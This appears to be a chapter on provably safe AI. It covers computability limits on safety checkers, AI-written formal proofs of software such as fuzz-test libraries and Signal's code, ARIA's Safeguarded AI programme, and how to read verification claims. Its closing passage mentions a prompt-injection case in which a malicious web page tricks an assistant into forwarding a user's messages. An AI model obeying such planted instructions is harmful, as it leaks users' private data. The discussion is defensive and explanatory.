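A different kind of objection is that provable safety is impossible in principle. It is usually based on theorems about the limits of algorithms, such as Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then deletes the user's files. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

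But the theorem concerns a checker that has to work for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. Consider a heating controller that computes a temperature z in some complicated way and then outputs

min(30, max(5, z)).

The output always lies between 5 and 30 degrees as long as the calculation of z finishes, which a time limit with a default value can ensure. The proof does not depend on how the program computes z, so z could come from a network with a trillion parameters.

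An engineer who builds a system to be verified can also use a checker that rejects any program without a proof. Such a checker can always finish and never accept an unsafe program. Rice's theorem implies only that it will reject some safe programs too, so it is sound but incomplete, like many of the neural network verifiers in earlier sections. Strict type systems have the same limitation, and people still write useful software in languages that use them.

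Other, less familiar arguments use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system, there is a limit L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L.

To see why, suppose a system could prove such a statement for L = 1,000,000 bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. If the search takes 5,000 bits of code and L takes another 20, a 5,020-bit program has printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

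An AI can be more complex than its verifier's axioms and still have properties that the verifier can prove. For example, if a network has a billion random weights and its output passes through the heating formula, the limits of 5 and 30 degrees still hold, even though the network is almost certainly far too complex for its complexity to be provable. Chaitin's theorem does rule out some proofs that a safety engineer might want, such as a proof that a very large set of weights has no shorter description and therefore no hidden regularity.

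Rice's theorem matters more in practice for general-purpose agents, because people can ask them to run any program. No method can approve every safe request and reject every unsafe one. An engineer can still prove that a guard never lets the agent send data to an address outside an approved list, because the guard checks each address directly without having to predict what the program will do. No similar guard exists for "never contributes to harm", since the harm may happen long after the action and depend on other people.

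Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So if an AI accepts a successor only after proving that everything the successor can prove is true, it can't accept one that uses the same axioms. People have to trust some starting point without a proof from within the system.

For neural networks of a fixed size, NP-hardness is the more relevant limit, and it too leaves many individual networks within reach.

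### Proofs that AI writes

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, their third and fourth steps, writing the code and proving it correct, were the hard ones for conventional software. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel had taken about 20 person-years. By late 2026, both steps took much less work because of AI.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the startup Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which run software on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz maintains such tests for widely used open-source libraries. The researchers turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a set size, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs.

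According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs in 123 libraries. Each program is proved to exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

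Proofs on this scale are possible because people write programs with a regular structure. Suppose a program copies n bytes into an n-byte buffer. It writes each byte at position i, which starts at 0 and rises by one after each byte until it reaches n. Every write therefore happens at a position from 0 to n − 1, which is inside the buffer. The argument is the same for ten bytes and for 64 million. A trained network's weights rarely contain such a simple rule, so verifiers have to split the network's behaviour into many cases.

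The proofs apply to compiled programs that run on a single thread, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover parts of a library that the test never uses. An image decoder that returned the wrong picture without crashing would still satisfy the proven property. Claude repaired some bugs before proving the programs safe, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired versions. Claude failed to prove some targets safe, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets so that others can try.

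Keles puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines, or about four million per test program. People won't read these proofs and don't need to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely. In Anthropic's project, it was the kernel of Rocq, an established proof assistant.

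Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to verify security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the security requirements, which people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, reading the trusted lines would take six or seven weeks of full-time work, compared with about 36 years for the proofs.

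The security firm Zellic has also announced a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. The proof covers a Linux process from start to finish, including its copy of the standard C library. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler. Neural network verifiers would gain the same advantage if they could analyse the deployed code with its actual rounding.

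These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about automated proof, but they don't remove the other obstacles. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Anthropic's Boris Cherny asked a Claude model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. It produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but stress that it doesn't show the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification and the model.

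The agent toolkit also shows how easily people could misread such a claim. Even a complete proof would cover only the code that passes messages and runs tools. It wouldn't establish any limits on what the language model does with those tools, except where the code blocks an action.

None of this work tests the first of Tegmark and Omohundro's steps, extracting knowledge from a neural network, because the libraries, Signal and the C library were ordinary programs to begin with. Verified software can still make AI safer indirectly, for example by protecting the computers that store a model's weights or by enforcing an agent's permissions.

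### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a research programme closely related to the framework. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when the framework appeared. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in formal verification, category theory (a branch of mathematics useful for combining models) and how people and institutions would use such systems. In early October 2026, ARIA still listed the programme and its funding as open.

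The open funding call shows that the programme is active, but it is not evidence that the approach works. A convincing result would combine all three components for one real task: a world model that engineers have tested against measurements, a specification that the people affected accept, and a verifier fast enough to check the AI's decisions. A power grid or a factory would be a more realistic first case than a general assistant, because the equations and limits of grids and factories are already fairly well known.

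### Questions to ask about a claim

Keles warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. Five questions make such a claim specific enough to judge, and the table applies them to the proofs about Signal's code.

| Question | Answer for Signal |
|---|---|
| Which property? | Outsiders can't learn the key that two people agree on at the start. Each person is communicating with the right key holder. Stealing a key doesn't reveal earlier messages, and the conversation can become secure again after a theft. |
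| Over which inputs? | Whatever messages an attacker sends, within two mathematical models of an attacker |
| Under which model of the world? | A description of what each AArch64 processor instruction does, plus assumptions about cryptography |
| For which component? | The unmodified code in Signal's library for the opening handshake and for changing keys during a conversation |
| Checked by what? | The kernel of Lean, with about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions |

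A symbolic proof assumes that the attacker can intercept and change messages but can't break the encryption. A computational proof assumes that the attacker has limited computing power, and shows that an attack has only a very small chance of success if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If someone discovered an easy way to solve one of those problems, the proof would still be valid but would lose its practical value.

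The answers also show where an attacker might look next. A model of what instructions compute usually leaves out their timing and power use, and attackers can sometimes recover secrets by measuring these. The proofs are about a library, so they don't cover the screen, the keyboard or a stolen phone that was left unlocked.

This is a strong claim by the standards of the field, because the property matters to users and the proof covers the code that people run. Yet all the proven properties would still hold if a user gave an AI assistant permission to read the messages and a malicious web page tricked it into forwarding them. To rule this out, someone would have to prove something about the assistant's permissions, such as that no program with access to the messages can send data anywhere else. That proof wouldn't require analyzing the assistant's weights, but the restriction would also stop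 the assistant from sending replies.
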